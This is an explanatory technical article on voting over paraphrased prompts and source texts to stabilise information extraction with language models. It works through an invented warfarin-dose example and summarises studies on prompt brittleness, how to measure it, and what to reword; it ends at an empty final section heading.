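# Voting over paraphrased inputs to make information extraction with language models more robust

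## What voting over paraphrases is and what problem it addresses

Voting over paraphrases is a technique for getting more consistent answers from a language model. A user gives the model several versions of the same input, worded differently but meant to be equivalent, collects an answer for each, and keeps the answer that most versions produce. The technique requires extra calls to the model but no retraining, so it works with commercial models that customers can access only by sending text. Whether it also improves accuracy depends on the task, the model and the quality of the paraphrases.

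One use for it is information extraction, which means turning text into structured data such as names, dates, relations or filled form fields. Take an invented line from a hospital note:

> Warfarin 5 mg daily, reduced to 3 mg from Monday.

To be useful in a pharmacy database, that sentence must become a record, which is a group of related fields: drug, warfarin; current dose, 3 mg; frequency, daily; start, Monday. Each field is a slot to fill, and the note is the source text.

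A general-purpose language model can extract information from a document using only a written prompt. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical prompt. A standing instruction assigns the model the role of document extraction assistant and requires answers in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. The request contains the task, the document, and a list of the wanted fields with a description of each. The descriptions matter because a single invoice can have one customer name on the letter and a different one taken from the contract, and the list has a separate field for each.

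### When the wording changes the answer

Information extraction with language models can be brittle, meaning that the answer can change when the source text, the question or the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning.

*Text2NGAC* (2026) measured how paraphrasing affects accuracy on a real extraction task, turning written access rules (who may view or edit which medical record, for example) into machine-readable permissions. One model paraphrased 40 sentences from each of three document collections, and a second model discarded ten of the 120 paraphrases because it judged that their meaning had shifted. Under exact matching, a single extracting model's accuracy was 36 to 50 percentage points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. Roughly half of that drop came from the scoring method, which penalised the extractor for copying, say, "submit" from a paraphrase when the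 reference answer had "send". After re-scoring by meaning, accuracy was still about 14 to 19 points lower, although the samples were small and the uncertainty range for the 14-point figure just reaches zero.

That result supports voting over paraphrases but also counts against it. The paraphrases were, on average, harder for the model than the original sentences, so including them in the vote adds less accurate answers. Some of the gap probably comes from the set-up, because the examples in the prompt and the reference answers both followed the original phrasing. In new documents the original wording has no such advantage, and it may be just as likely as a paraphrase to cause an error.

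In the warfarin case, suppose it does. The field is the current dose, and the model sees the note in three wordings:

| Version | Wording | Dose returned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Warfarin 5 mg daily, reduced to 3 mg from Monday. | 5 mg |
| First rewrite | From Monday the daily warfarin dose goes down from 5 mg to 3 mg. | 3 mg |
| Second rewrite | The daily dose of warfarin, previously 5 mg, is 3 mg from Monday on. | 3 mg |

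If the model read only the original wording, the old dose would go into the record, but with the vote, 3 mg wins by two to one. Each version of the input given to the model, including the original, is called a view. The agreement is the share of views that give the winning answer, here two thirds.

### The procedure

1. Write the rewrites. A language model usually does this. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, request all the rewrites of a question in one call, with orders to keep the exact meaning and the correct answer, to copy any answer options and formatting requirements unchanged, and to leave out nothing that the answer depends on.
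2. Check the rewrites. A rewrite that has lost a dose, a negation or a name should not get a vote. The screening in *Text2NGAC*, where a second model compares each paraphrase with its original, is one way to do it.
3. Extract from each view separately, with the same field definitions every time. The model must not see the answers it gave to the other views.
4. Bring the answers to a common form. "3 mg", "3mg" and "three milligrams" are one answer, and a program that compares strings will count them as three.
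5. Vote, field by field or record by record, and return the winner, or return nothing if the votes do not settle the matter. Returning nothing, or passing the item to a person, is abstention.

People often skip checking and converting answers to a common form, because a demonstration runs without these steps. In extraction, they probably deserve as much care as the vote, because a field such as a dose has no list of possible answers in the prompt, as a multiple-choice question does.

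### Plurality and majority

Write $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for the answers from $k$ views, after step 4, and let $n(c)$ be the number of views that gave the answer $c$. The usual rule, which both Kozodoi and colleagues and the older work on repeated sampling use, is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \; n(c)$$

In words, each view has one vote, and the rule picks the answer with the most votes. Kozodoi and colleagues break ties at random.

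This is strictly a plurality vote, although most of the literature calls it a majority vote. It keeps the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half of the views give it, whereas a majority vote keeps an answer only if more than half do. *MultiQ&A* (2025), which rewords questions on a large scale and pools the answers, is unusual in using the word "plurality".

Plurality and majority voting give the same result when there are three views and two candidate answers, but they can differ when there are more of either. If five views of the warfarin note return 3 mg, 3 mg, 5 mg, 2 mg and an empty field, plurality voting selects 3 mg with two votes out of five, while majority voting selects no answer.

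Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, asked a model in thirty wordings where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. The model had to answer from memory, with no source text. Four prompts, including the original wording, produced the correct "Heidelberg", seven produced "Erlangen, Germany", and the rest produced sixteen other answers. The system added up the model's probabilities for each answer instead of counting votes, and it returned Erlangen. A plurality count would also have chosen Erlangen, with seven votes out of thirty. A majority rule needs sixteen votes, so it would have abstained, which for a medical record or a contract is surely better than returning a wrong answer.

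In extraction, the correct output is often a set. If a paragraph mentions four drugs, keeping only the most frequent answer would lose three of them. Systems that extract sets therefore vote on each candidate item and keep every item that reaches a threshold. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) collected 180 outputs per document and kept an entity or relation if it appeared in at least 91 of them, a strict majority. The biomedical system in *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning* (2026) sets its threshold at half the number of outputs, rounded up. It uses three outputs, so an item needs two votes, which is a majority. With four outputs, the same formula would also accept an item with two votes, which is only half.

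### Methods that are easy to confuse with it

Resampling, also known as self-consistency, means giving the model the same input several times with random decoding and voting on the answers. A language model draws each next word from a list of probabilities, so identical inputs can lead to different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, resampling submits "What is the capital of France?" repeatedly, while paraphrasing also submits "Which city serves as France's capital?". If the terse wording of the original warfarin note pulls the model towards the first number, three draws from that note may well all give 5 mg. The two methods can also be combined, as when Kozodoi and colleagues sampled at the same temperature in both arms of their comparison. They tested question answering, mathematics and sentiment classification,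 and found a somewhat larger gain from paraphrasing.

Extraction systems use resampling too. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Texts via Large Language Model* (2025) runs the model three times and gives each word the label that most runs assign to it.

Another option is to keep the wording the same and use several models. In *MADP* (2026), a document-processing pipeline, several models can extract from the same document in parallel. Values they agree on get a higher confidence score, and fields they disagree on go to a human reviewer. The hope is that models with different training make different mistakes. Paraphrasing uses only one model, so it can't be expected to correct a fact or convention that the model has wrong, but the operator doesn't have to run and pay for several models.

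Paraphrases can also be used in training. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) take the majority answer across different phrasings of a prompt and train the model to give that answer whatever the phrasing. The vote happens once, during training, so the finished model needs only one call per input. *PANER* (2025) uses a simpler method for named entity recognition, the task of finding and labelling names in text. A language model writes two new versions of each training sentence, leaving the marked names unchanged, to enlarge the training set. Both methods need a model whose weights the operator can change, and neither produces a vote count for a new document that the operator might use to spot a doubtful answer.

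Several extraction systems vote over views that are not paraphrases. *MvP* (2023), which extracts opinions from reviews as small tuples, varies the order in which the model writes the elements of the tuple. The biomedical system expresses the same input as code in three programming languages. Zhao and Wang use three prompts with the same format, telling the model to favour typical relations in one, allowing any combination in another, and taking a middle position in the third. The success of these systems shows that voting on extracted items is workable. It is weaker evidence about rewording, because an instruction to be stricter changes what the model should return.

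### Where the method came from

Voting over paraphrases grew out of test-time augmentation, a method first used on images, which means making several altered copies of an input when the model is used, running the model on each and pooling the predictions. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic version, in use since 2012, which cuts five patches from a photograph, adds the mirror image of each and averages the network's predictions over the ten. The paper also found that pooling can do harm that overall accuracy figures had hidden. With one common network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, pooling improved overall accuracy, but a little over a third of the labels it changed came out wrong. Cropping often caused these errors, because it can remove the feature that distinguishes one flower from another.

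Work on text followed in 2019 with *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, in which Jiang, Xu and colleagues had a model fill in the blank in short factual prompts. The model BERT ranked Intel first for "DirectX is developed by" but correctly ranked Microsoft first for "DirectX is created by". Jiang and colleagues generated alternative prompts by translating the originals into German and back, and by searching Wikipedia for sentences that link the same pairs of names. They then averaged the log probabilities of the answers across prompts, or learned a weight for each prompt from training examples. On a benchmark of factual recall, accuracy rose from 31.1% with one handwritten prompt to 34.1% with the best single prompt and 39.6% with a combination. These gains come from both finding better prompts and combining them, so they do not isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

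Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced resampling in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses per question, discarded the reasoning and voted on the final answers. This raised one large model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also tried voting across prompts, using three handwritten sets of examples. On the same problems, a smaller model scored 17.1% without voting, 18.6% with voting across prompts and 27.7% with resampling. This comparison is only weak evidence about paraphrasing, because resampling had 40 votes rather than three and different sets of worked examples are not rewordings of a question. It may still help explain why resampling became the default.

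Kamoda and colleagues then applied test-time augmentation, a technique used on images, to factual prompts and kept the name. They varied the prompts by replacing words with synonyms, back-translating, and deleting minor words, much as the image version crops and flips pictures.

### What the vote takes for granted

The first assumption, that the rewrites keep the meaning, is harder to satisfy for text than for images. A flipped picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, as Kamoda and colleagues point out, whereas replacing one word can change what a sentence means. When they translated the Gadamer question into Japanese and back, one of their thirty versions became a question about "the goodly places", and the model answered with the Mount of Olives. That error is easy to spot, but the dangerous errors in extraction are small. For example, if the earlier dose was 5 mg and a rewrite turns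 "reduced to 3 mg" into "reduced by 3 mg", a model that reads the rewrite correctly will return 2 mg instead of 3 mg.

Voting also requires a program to recognize when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to problems with a fixed set of answers for this reason. In the Gadamer case, some prompts produced "Erlangen" and others "Erlangen, Germany", which an exact comparison counts as different answers. Merging them would have been correct, but it would have given the wrong answer more votes.

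Finally, the views must not all be wrong on the same items, because voting can only choose among the answers they give. If the model takes "current dose" to mean the first dose mentioned, a rewrite that puts 3 mg first may lead it to the correct answer, but rewrites that all keep the original order will return 5 mg unanimously. This tendency of views to be wrong on the same items is called error correlation, and it can easily arise when one model reads several versions of the same sentence. Kozodoi and colleagues, who recommend the method, warn that voting can amplify confidently wrong answers and advise against treating the share of votes as a calibrated probability where the stakes are high.

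## Measuring whether rewording changes the extracted answers

Voting over paraphrases is worth the extra model calls only if rewording changes the extracted answers and a vote can repair those changes. A short test on a sample of documents gives a good idea of both before anyone builds the voting system, and it needs no reference answers. The test runs extraction five times on one wording of each document, then once on each of five wordings, and compares how often a field changes in each set of runs.

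Nothing differs between the five repeats except the model's random draws, so any change there is sampling noise. The five wordings carry the same noise plus the effect of the wording. Subtracting one from the other gives the brittleness:

$$\text{brittleness} = D_{\text{wordings}} - D_{\text{repeats}}$$

Here $D_{\text{repeats}}$ is the share of fields with more than one distinct answer across the five repeats, and $D_{\text{wordings}}$ is the corresponding share across the five wordings.

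Both halves of the test need the same model, temperature and field definitions. They also need the same number of calls, since a field has more chances to change in ten extractions than in five. The rewrites should change only one part of the input, such as the instruction or the source text, and someone should read them before the test. If a rewrite changes a drug's dose, for example, a correct extraction from it will be miscounted as brittleness.

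### How much changes without any rewording

Without repeated samples from the unaltered prompt, it is easy to attribute every change in the answers to the rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026), which examines how researchers measure the effect of altering a prompt, argues that any such effect needs a reference for comparison. Those repeated samples are one option.

Extraction results can vary widely between runs on the same input. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that extracts which healthcare organisations use which software. Three identical calls on one page returned 1, 39 and 2 relations. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compared two runs of one model on 50 court judgments, using F1 to measure how much the extracted lists overlapped. F1 between the runs was 78.3% for legal issues and 73.2% for citations, compared with 88.1% and 97.1% between two human experts. Someone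 who ran the original once and a paraphrase once could therefore see about a quarter of the citations change and wrongly attribute the whole change to the paraphrase.

An overall score can stay the same while individual fields switch between right and wrong, so the test counts fields. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) ran open models three times each and found that the standard deviation of their F1 scores was often below three points, although one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was much less stable. Even a small deviation in F1 doesn't rule out changes in individual fields.

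How much answers vary because of wording rather than random noise also differs greatly from task to task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had vision-language models score how far an instructed task had progressed. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used open-ended prompts and found that most of the variety was there without any rewording. Responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for responses to paraphrases. Neither result is much of a guide to extraction from invoices or hospital notes, so the effect of rewording needs to be measured on those tasks directly.

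At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable next word, so repeats should in principle be identical. A few are still worth running because not all commercial providers guarantee identical output. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), a study of when a moderator should step into an online discussion, also paired five instruction variants with five repeats. The first two repeats agreed completely for all six models, and judgments were broadly consistent across the variants. However, two of the variants also warned against intervening too often, which changes the task as well as the wording.

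### A worked example

Suppose a hospital samples 50 medication notes with four fields each, for a total of 200 fields. It runs each note five times in the original wording and once in each of five wordings, which takes 500 calls. In this invented example, 16 fields (8%) change at least once across the repeats, and 54 fields (27%) change across the wordings. The brittleness is the difference, 38 fields or 19 percentage points.

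The margin of error depends on how many fields changed in only one half of the test. If 12 fields changed in both halves, 4 only in the repeats and 42 only across the wordings, the 95% interval runs from about 13 to 25 points. This interval is slightly too narrow because fields from the same note tend to change together.

Those 38 fields are not yet a case for voting. A change can mean a different fact, as when one view gives 3 mg and another 5 mg. It can mean the same fact written differently, such as "Monday" and "from Monday". Or the output may break the required format, so that the program cannot read the record at all. The hospital sorts its changed fields by hand:

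| Kind of change | Five repeats | Five wordings | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output breaks the format | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| Same fact, written differently | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Different fact | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| All changed fields | 16 | 54 | 38 |

A field with several kinds of change counts only once. It counts as a different fact if any two readable answers conflict. If none conflict but any output failed, it counts as a format failure.

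The extracted fact itself changes with the wording in only 9 of the 38 fields, which account for 4.5 of the 19 points. The hospital could probably remove most of the other differences with stricter output settings and better matching, without paying to run more paraphrases.

### Broken output

Rewording an instruction can break the output format without changing the model's decision. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury tested eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters each on 4,000 short news items. The models classified each item into one of four categories and returned a JSON object resembling an extraction record. It contained the category, a supporting span of five to ten words, and three trigger phrases, with the span and phrases copied from the text. They wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases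 with identical requirements, and ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2.

Five of the models produced readable JSON at fairly steady rates whatever the prompt, Mistral among them. The other three did not:

| Outputs with readable JSON | Base prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
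| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |

Maiti and Chowdhury also recovered the category from broken outputs wherever they could still read it. For Qwen2.5, the category under the base prompt matched the category under each paraphrase on 94% to 95% of items. Three repeats of the base prompt gave the same category on 97.7%. So rewording changed at least two to four percent of the categories, which is a small effect. But with two of the paraphrases, Qwen2.5 produced about two thirds fewer readable records. In one example, the category was right, but the model had listed the three trigger phrases without the square brackets that JSON requires.

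Olmo-3 is the exception, with categories that matched between the base prompt and a paraphrase on only 20% to 35% of items. However, repeating the base prompt gave a consistent category on only 34% of items, so paraphrasing doesn't explain all of the mismatches.

Some outputs were readable JSON but not valid records. No combination of model and prompt met every requirement, such as copying the span exactly, in more than 58% of outputs.

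These figures are probably close to a worst case. The models were small, and Maiti and Chowdhury deliberately did not enforce the format or repair broken output, whereas many model services can now force output to fit a schema. Without that enforcement, a view with unreadable output adds no vote. A system that voted over these four Qwen2.5 prompts would have lost two of its four votes on many of the items.

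### The same fact in different words

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring and not from the models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, always taking the most probable next word. They scored the answers both by conventional rules and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under conventional scoring and half a point with the judge.

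A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, conventional scoring with software that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's.

The argument applies only partly to extraction. The Gemma-2 figure hardly transfers, because the conventional method there compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options, which an extraction system that reads generated text does not do. The benchmark closest to extraction is NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a story supplied in the prompt. Its conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit against a reference answer of "50 years". Extraction fields often contain doses, dates and names, which can be mis-scored in the same way, and in *Text2NGAC* rigid scoring accounted for roughly half of the drop in accuracy on paraphrases. Anyone running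 the brittleness test should therefore convert the answers to a common form before counting changes.

Some changes remain even when people judge the answers by meaning. Annotators working for Hua and colleagues checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. For someone filling a database, the other 27% looks like a lot, even though twelve templates give more chances of a change than five.

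A lenient judge can also hide differences in format that matter in production. A pharmacy program written to read "3 mg" may reject "three milligrams", even though they mean the same thing. Equivalence is also harder to judge in free text. On NarrativeQA, the judge agreed less with the annotators than it did on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and the annotators agreed less with one another.

### Different facts

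Restricting a field to a closed list of values removes most of the matching problem, but answers still change. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) examined 1,500 discharge summaries from a US hospital. For each note, the models had to mark 17 flags, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury, as "yes", "no" or "not documented", and choose one main reason for admission from a list of 47. Murin requested these fields with three prompts: a prose description, a version that required supporting quotations first, and a questionnaire. Each prompt was run on all the notes with GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4, at a temperature of zero.

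Most flags are "not documented" in most notes, so two prompts will agree often whatever they do. Murin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each prompt returns each value. If two prompts both return "not documented" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

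Correcting for chance agreement can change the results considerably. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. All five models looked consistent on raw agreement, with the best three at about 90%. Those three had kappa scores between 0.64 and 0.67, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored about 0.31. The study gives no flip rates, and some of its paraphrases slightly change the question, such as asking whether university should be free in one version and whether it would be fair to remove the financial burden in another.

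In the discharge summaries, the median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the larger one. Most disagreements were about how to record something the notes didn't mention. In a larger sample of 6,500 notes, 68.6% of disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the median kappas rose to 0.81 and 0.91.

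Whether the difference between "no" and "not documented" matters depends on how the data will be used. An auditor checking that staff assessed each patient's risk of falling needs to tell them apart, but someone counting patients at risk can treat them the same. The problem seems to be that the model does not draw this distinction consistently. Voting would pick one reading for each note but would not clarify the definition. Murin recommends merging the two values or asking about documentation in a separate field.

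The results were different for the main reason for admission. Changing the prompt changed the larger model's answer on about one note in eight, and the small model's on 26% to 32% of notes, depending on the pair of prompts. Swapping the model while keeping the same prompt changed the answer on 46% to 48%. The disagreements were concentrated in catch-all categories such as "other", where several labels are plausible and the phrasing affects which one the model picks. Murin suggests addressing these disagreements with better prompts or by combining several extractions, which is the closest the study comes to recommending a vote.

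The study may understate how much wording matters in a new system. An automated procedure had already revised the questionnaire prompt to reduce its disagreements with the other two, and Murin excluded outputs that broke the format. Murin also did not reword the notes themselves. The study may also overstate the effect of wording, because the prompts differ in method too, and asking for quotations first gives the model an extra task. There were no reference answers, so the figures measure stability but not accuracy, and two prompts that agree may both give the wrong diagnosis.

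For ordered values, the size of a change matters as well as its frequency. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) classified work tasks by their exposure to automation and tested three rewordings of the labelling prompt on 1,000 tasks. The reworded prompts gave the same "exposed" or "not exposed" label as the original on 84% to 89% of tasks, and an exposure level within one step of the original on 96% to 98%. Most of the label changes came from small shifts in level across the cut-off.

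### Right answers lost and wrong answers recovered

If reference answers exist for part of the sample, the test can also show which way the changes go. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this for 13 models on factual questions and mathematics. They compared the verdict on each original question (correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted) with the most common verdict across its paraphrases. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

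| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, vote | Right answers lost | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 12.5% |

Losses are shares of the answers that were right at first, and recoveries are shares of those that were not. On SimpleQA, about 45 right answers were lost and 46 gained among 1,040 questions, so accuracy barely changed, and a team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that wording made no difference.

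Bad paraphrases cause some of these flips. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and was also the first judge of whether they kept the meaning. When GPT-5 also had to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, the share of questions on which the vote differed from the original answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the weaker Llama-3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. A large part of the apparent brittleness of strong models may therefore come from bad paraphrases.

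None of the four benchmarks is an extraction task, so the rates themselves do not apply to extraction. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues also took the vote over verdicts of right or wrong, so all the wrong answers to a question counted together. A working system would vote on the answers themselves, and the wrong ones would often split the vote.

### What to do with the result

If broken output makes up most of the excess, the format is the first thing to fix. The operator can force the output to fit the schema, repair trivial errors such as missing brackets, or drop a wording that keeps failing, and then run the test again. Voting before the format is fixed is wasteful, because the operator pays for five views and may be able to count only two.

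Differences in spelling require better matching of answers. It also helps to state the required form in the field description, for example a number followed by "mg". When the changes are concentrated in one field and involve what a value means, such as the difference between "no" and "not documented", that field's definition needs rewriting.

Sometimes the extracted facts change almost as often across repeated runs on the same wording as across paraphrases. Resampling or lowering the temperature is then natural to try, since neither risks a bad paraphrase.

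Voting over paraphrases is most justified when, after these repairs, the extracted facts still differ between versions of the input by clearly more than the noise. Even then, the test shows only that the answers differ, and voting helps only if the right answer tends to be the most common one. If rewording barely changes the answers, voting can't correct much. The answers may still be wrong, and checking that requires reference answers.

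## Choosing what to reword: the instruction, the question, the document or the output order

The views in a vote can differ in any part of the extraction prompt. The operator can reword the general instruction, the question that asks for a particular field, or the source text. The operator can also keep the wording and change only the order in which the model writes the fields.

The warfarin note and its record of drug, current dose, frequency and start date can serve as the example for all four options. Suppose the field description defines the current dose as the last dose ordered in the note.

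| Part that changes | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Extract the medication record from this note. | Read the note below and fill in the medication record. |
| Question | What is the current dose? | What is the last dose ordered? |
| Source text | Warfarin 5 mg daily, reduced to 3 mg from Monday. | From Monday the daily warfarin dose goes down from 5 mg to 3 mg. |
| Output order | drug, dose, frequency, start | start, dose, drug, frequency |

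### The instruction

Rewording the instruction leaves the note unchanged, so every version of the prompt contains the same text. The value "3 mg" is at characters 33 to 36 of the note whichever instruction the model receives, and a program can check that it occurs there.

Rewording the instruction exposes answers that depend on how the task is worded. It helps less when the difficulty is in the note itself. If the model returns 5 mg because that number comes first in the note, it will probably return 5 mg for each of five variants of "extract the record".

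The main risk of rewording an instruction is changing the task by accident. "Extract any medication changes" resembles "extract the medication record", but the first could return nothing for a patient whose dose stayed the same. Zhao and Wang change the task deliberately with their strict and relaxed prompts.

The form of an instruction can also bias the answers. In the discharge summaries that Murin studied, the questionnaire prompt's answers differed systematically from those of the other two prompts on several fields, and two rounds of automated revision cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. A vote among the three prompts would also have overruled the questionnaire, but it would have required three calls for every future note. If two of the three prompts had shared a bias, the vote would have kept their answer even when it was wrong.

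### The question

Many systems ask a separate question for each field, so the operator can reword the question for just the one field that the brittleness test showed to be unstable. Rewording the question also keeps the source text intact.

Rewording the question can change its scope. "What dose is the patient taking today?" may not have the same answer as "What is the current dose?", because on the Sunday before the dose changes, the correct answer to the "today" version is 5 mg.

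How much the question matters is clear from Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*. They extracted details such as adverse drug reactions from four collections of clinical and biomedical text, using five models, and changed only the questions. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the system finds). These are averages over the five models on the development data:

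| Questions | CaseReportBench | PHEE | DiscourseEE | MACCROBAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the field name | 63.3 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 37.9 |
| Expert question, the same for every document | 69.7 | 77.4 | 56.1 | 43.5 |
| Written by a model for each document, answers hidden | 54.6 | 56.0 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| Written by a model for each document, answers visible, then refined | 87.2 | 88.4 | 69.3 | 76.2 |

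The refined questions scored 18.6 points higher than the expert ones on average. This gain is an upper bound because the model that wrote the refined questions could see the correct answers. In a separate step, the same model rewrote any question that revealed an answer, but a question about skin symptoms, for example, is still a hint that the extractor should look for them.

Questions that the model wrote without seeing the answers gave worse results than no questions. It wrote about five per field, and the extractor returned more items, both right and wrong. On DiscourseEE, a collection of posts from online health forums, recall rose from 65.7% to 76.3% while precision fell from 37.4% to 28.8%. Sharif and colleagues then used the refined questions to train small models to write questions without seeing the answers. With the small models' questions, extraction matched or beat the expert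 baselines, so a team with labelled documents to train on can get some of the gain.

The questions in these sets differ in meaning, so the system has to pool their answers rather than take a vote. In one case report, a patient has four adverse reactions after starting the antidepressant paroxetine. A single general question finds two of them, and a set of questions about different kinds of symptom finds all four. If each reaction turns up under only one question, a majority vote discards all four. A model asked for "varied" questions may return some that reword the field and some that narrow it, so it helps to read them before choosing between voting and pooling.

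### The source text

Of the four options, only rewording the note can remove a difficulty in the note itself. Suppose the original note adds the new dose after a comma. If the model extracts 5 mg from the original and 3 mg from the reworded version, the original syntax probably caused the error.

Some evidence suggests that simpler syntax helps. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) splits complex sentences into short linked statements before extraction. It reports improvements of up to 32% in precision and up to 30% in recall for open information extraction, which pulls subject, relation and object out of a sentence without a fixed list of relations. But splitting a sentence probably distorts its facts less than free paraphrasing does.

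Guo, Yu and Liu use a language model to rewrite the words around the names in a text so that hard cases are easier for a small named entity recogniser, which needs no retraining. The method targets unfamiliar names, complex sentences and misleading neighbouring words. In their abstract, they report gains on every dataset they tried, but they give no figures and don't mention voting. The rewriting model presumably has to identify the names itself to leave them unchanged, and a small recogniser can benefit from the stronger model's ability to recognise them. The gains may not carry over when the same large model both rewrites and extracts, because the extractor then gets no help from a stronger model.

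In *How May I Help You?*, Van, Tang and Surdeanu (2021) simplified sentences from TACRED, a dataset in which a system must name the relation between two marked entities, such as a person and a job title. They used two ready-made simplifiers and two extraction models. Replacing the test sentences with simplified ones lowered F1 by 2.2 to 4.5 points. When they kept the original sentence wherever simplification had removed an entity, F1 still fell by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

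Part of that loss came from the unfamiliar style of the simplified sentences. When Van and colleagues trained the extractors on both original and simplified sentences, the gap shrank to 0.3–0.4 points for the older model and 1.6–1.9 points for the newer one. A general-purpose language model is not tied to one dataset's phrasing in this way. The simplifiers were also much weaker than current models, and each simplified sentence replaced the original instead of being used alongside it in a vote.

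The missing entities are the more lasting concern. One simplifier kept both entities in 66% of the training sentences and the other in 72%. Back-translation can also lose entities, and *Semi-supervised Relation Extraction via Data Augmentation and Consistency-training* (2023) had to constrain the translation to keep both.

Rewriting the document also changes character positions. In the rewritten warfarin note, "3 mg" is at characters 60 to 63, but the original has only 49 characters. The program can search the original for the winning value, which works for "3 mg" because it occurs once. The search fails if the value occurs more than once or if the rewrite changed its wording, for example from "daily" to "once a day".

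Long documents lose much more than single sentences do. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three open models of seven or eight billion parameters rephrase hospital notes. For two of them they broke a sample of the notes into single facts and checked which survived. On notes of more than 2,000 words:

| | Llama-3.1, whole note | Llama-3.1, in chunks | Mistral, whole note | Mistral, in chunks |
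|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts that the rewrite kept | 31% | 79% | 72% | 78% |
| Rewritten facts that the original supports | 90% | 87% | 96% | 94% |

The chunks of about 150 words kept many details from being lost, but they gave the model less context, and it got slightly more details wrong. Most errors were misreadings of the clinical context. Others involved measurements and timing, and one model mistook blood pressure values for respiration rates. The models were small, so a current one with a strict prompt should do better. Still, if three of five rewrites drop the start date, the vote will leave that field empty.

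No published trial seems to have tested voting over paraphrased source documents in information extraction. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Texts via Large Language Model* votes over repeated runs, and *Local LLM Ensembles for Zero-shot Portuguese Named Entity Recognition* (2025) votes over several models. The most similar work is in text classification. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), a language model rewrites each input, a separate classifier labels the original and the rewrites, and the system pools the predictions. Larger trials, such as the one by Kozodoi and colleagues, reword questions rather than source documents.

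Results from classification may not carry over to extraction, because a single label can still be correct after rephrasing loses many details. Liu and colleagues trained and tested prediction models on the rephrased notes. Predictions of death in hospital, readmission and billing group were about as accurate as with the original notes. Extraction is much more like another of their tasks, assigning diagnosis codes from a list of 8,000, where F1 fell by 4% to 10% when notes were rephrased as a whole.

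### The order of the output

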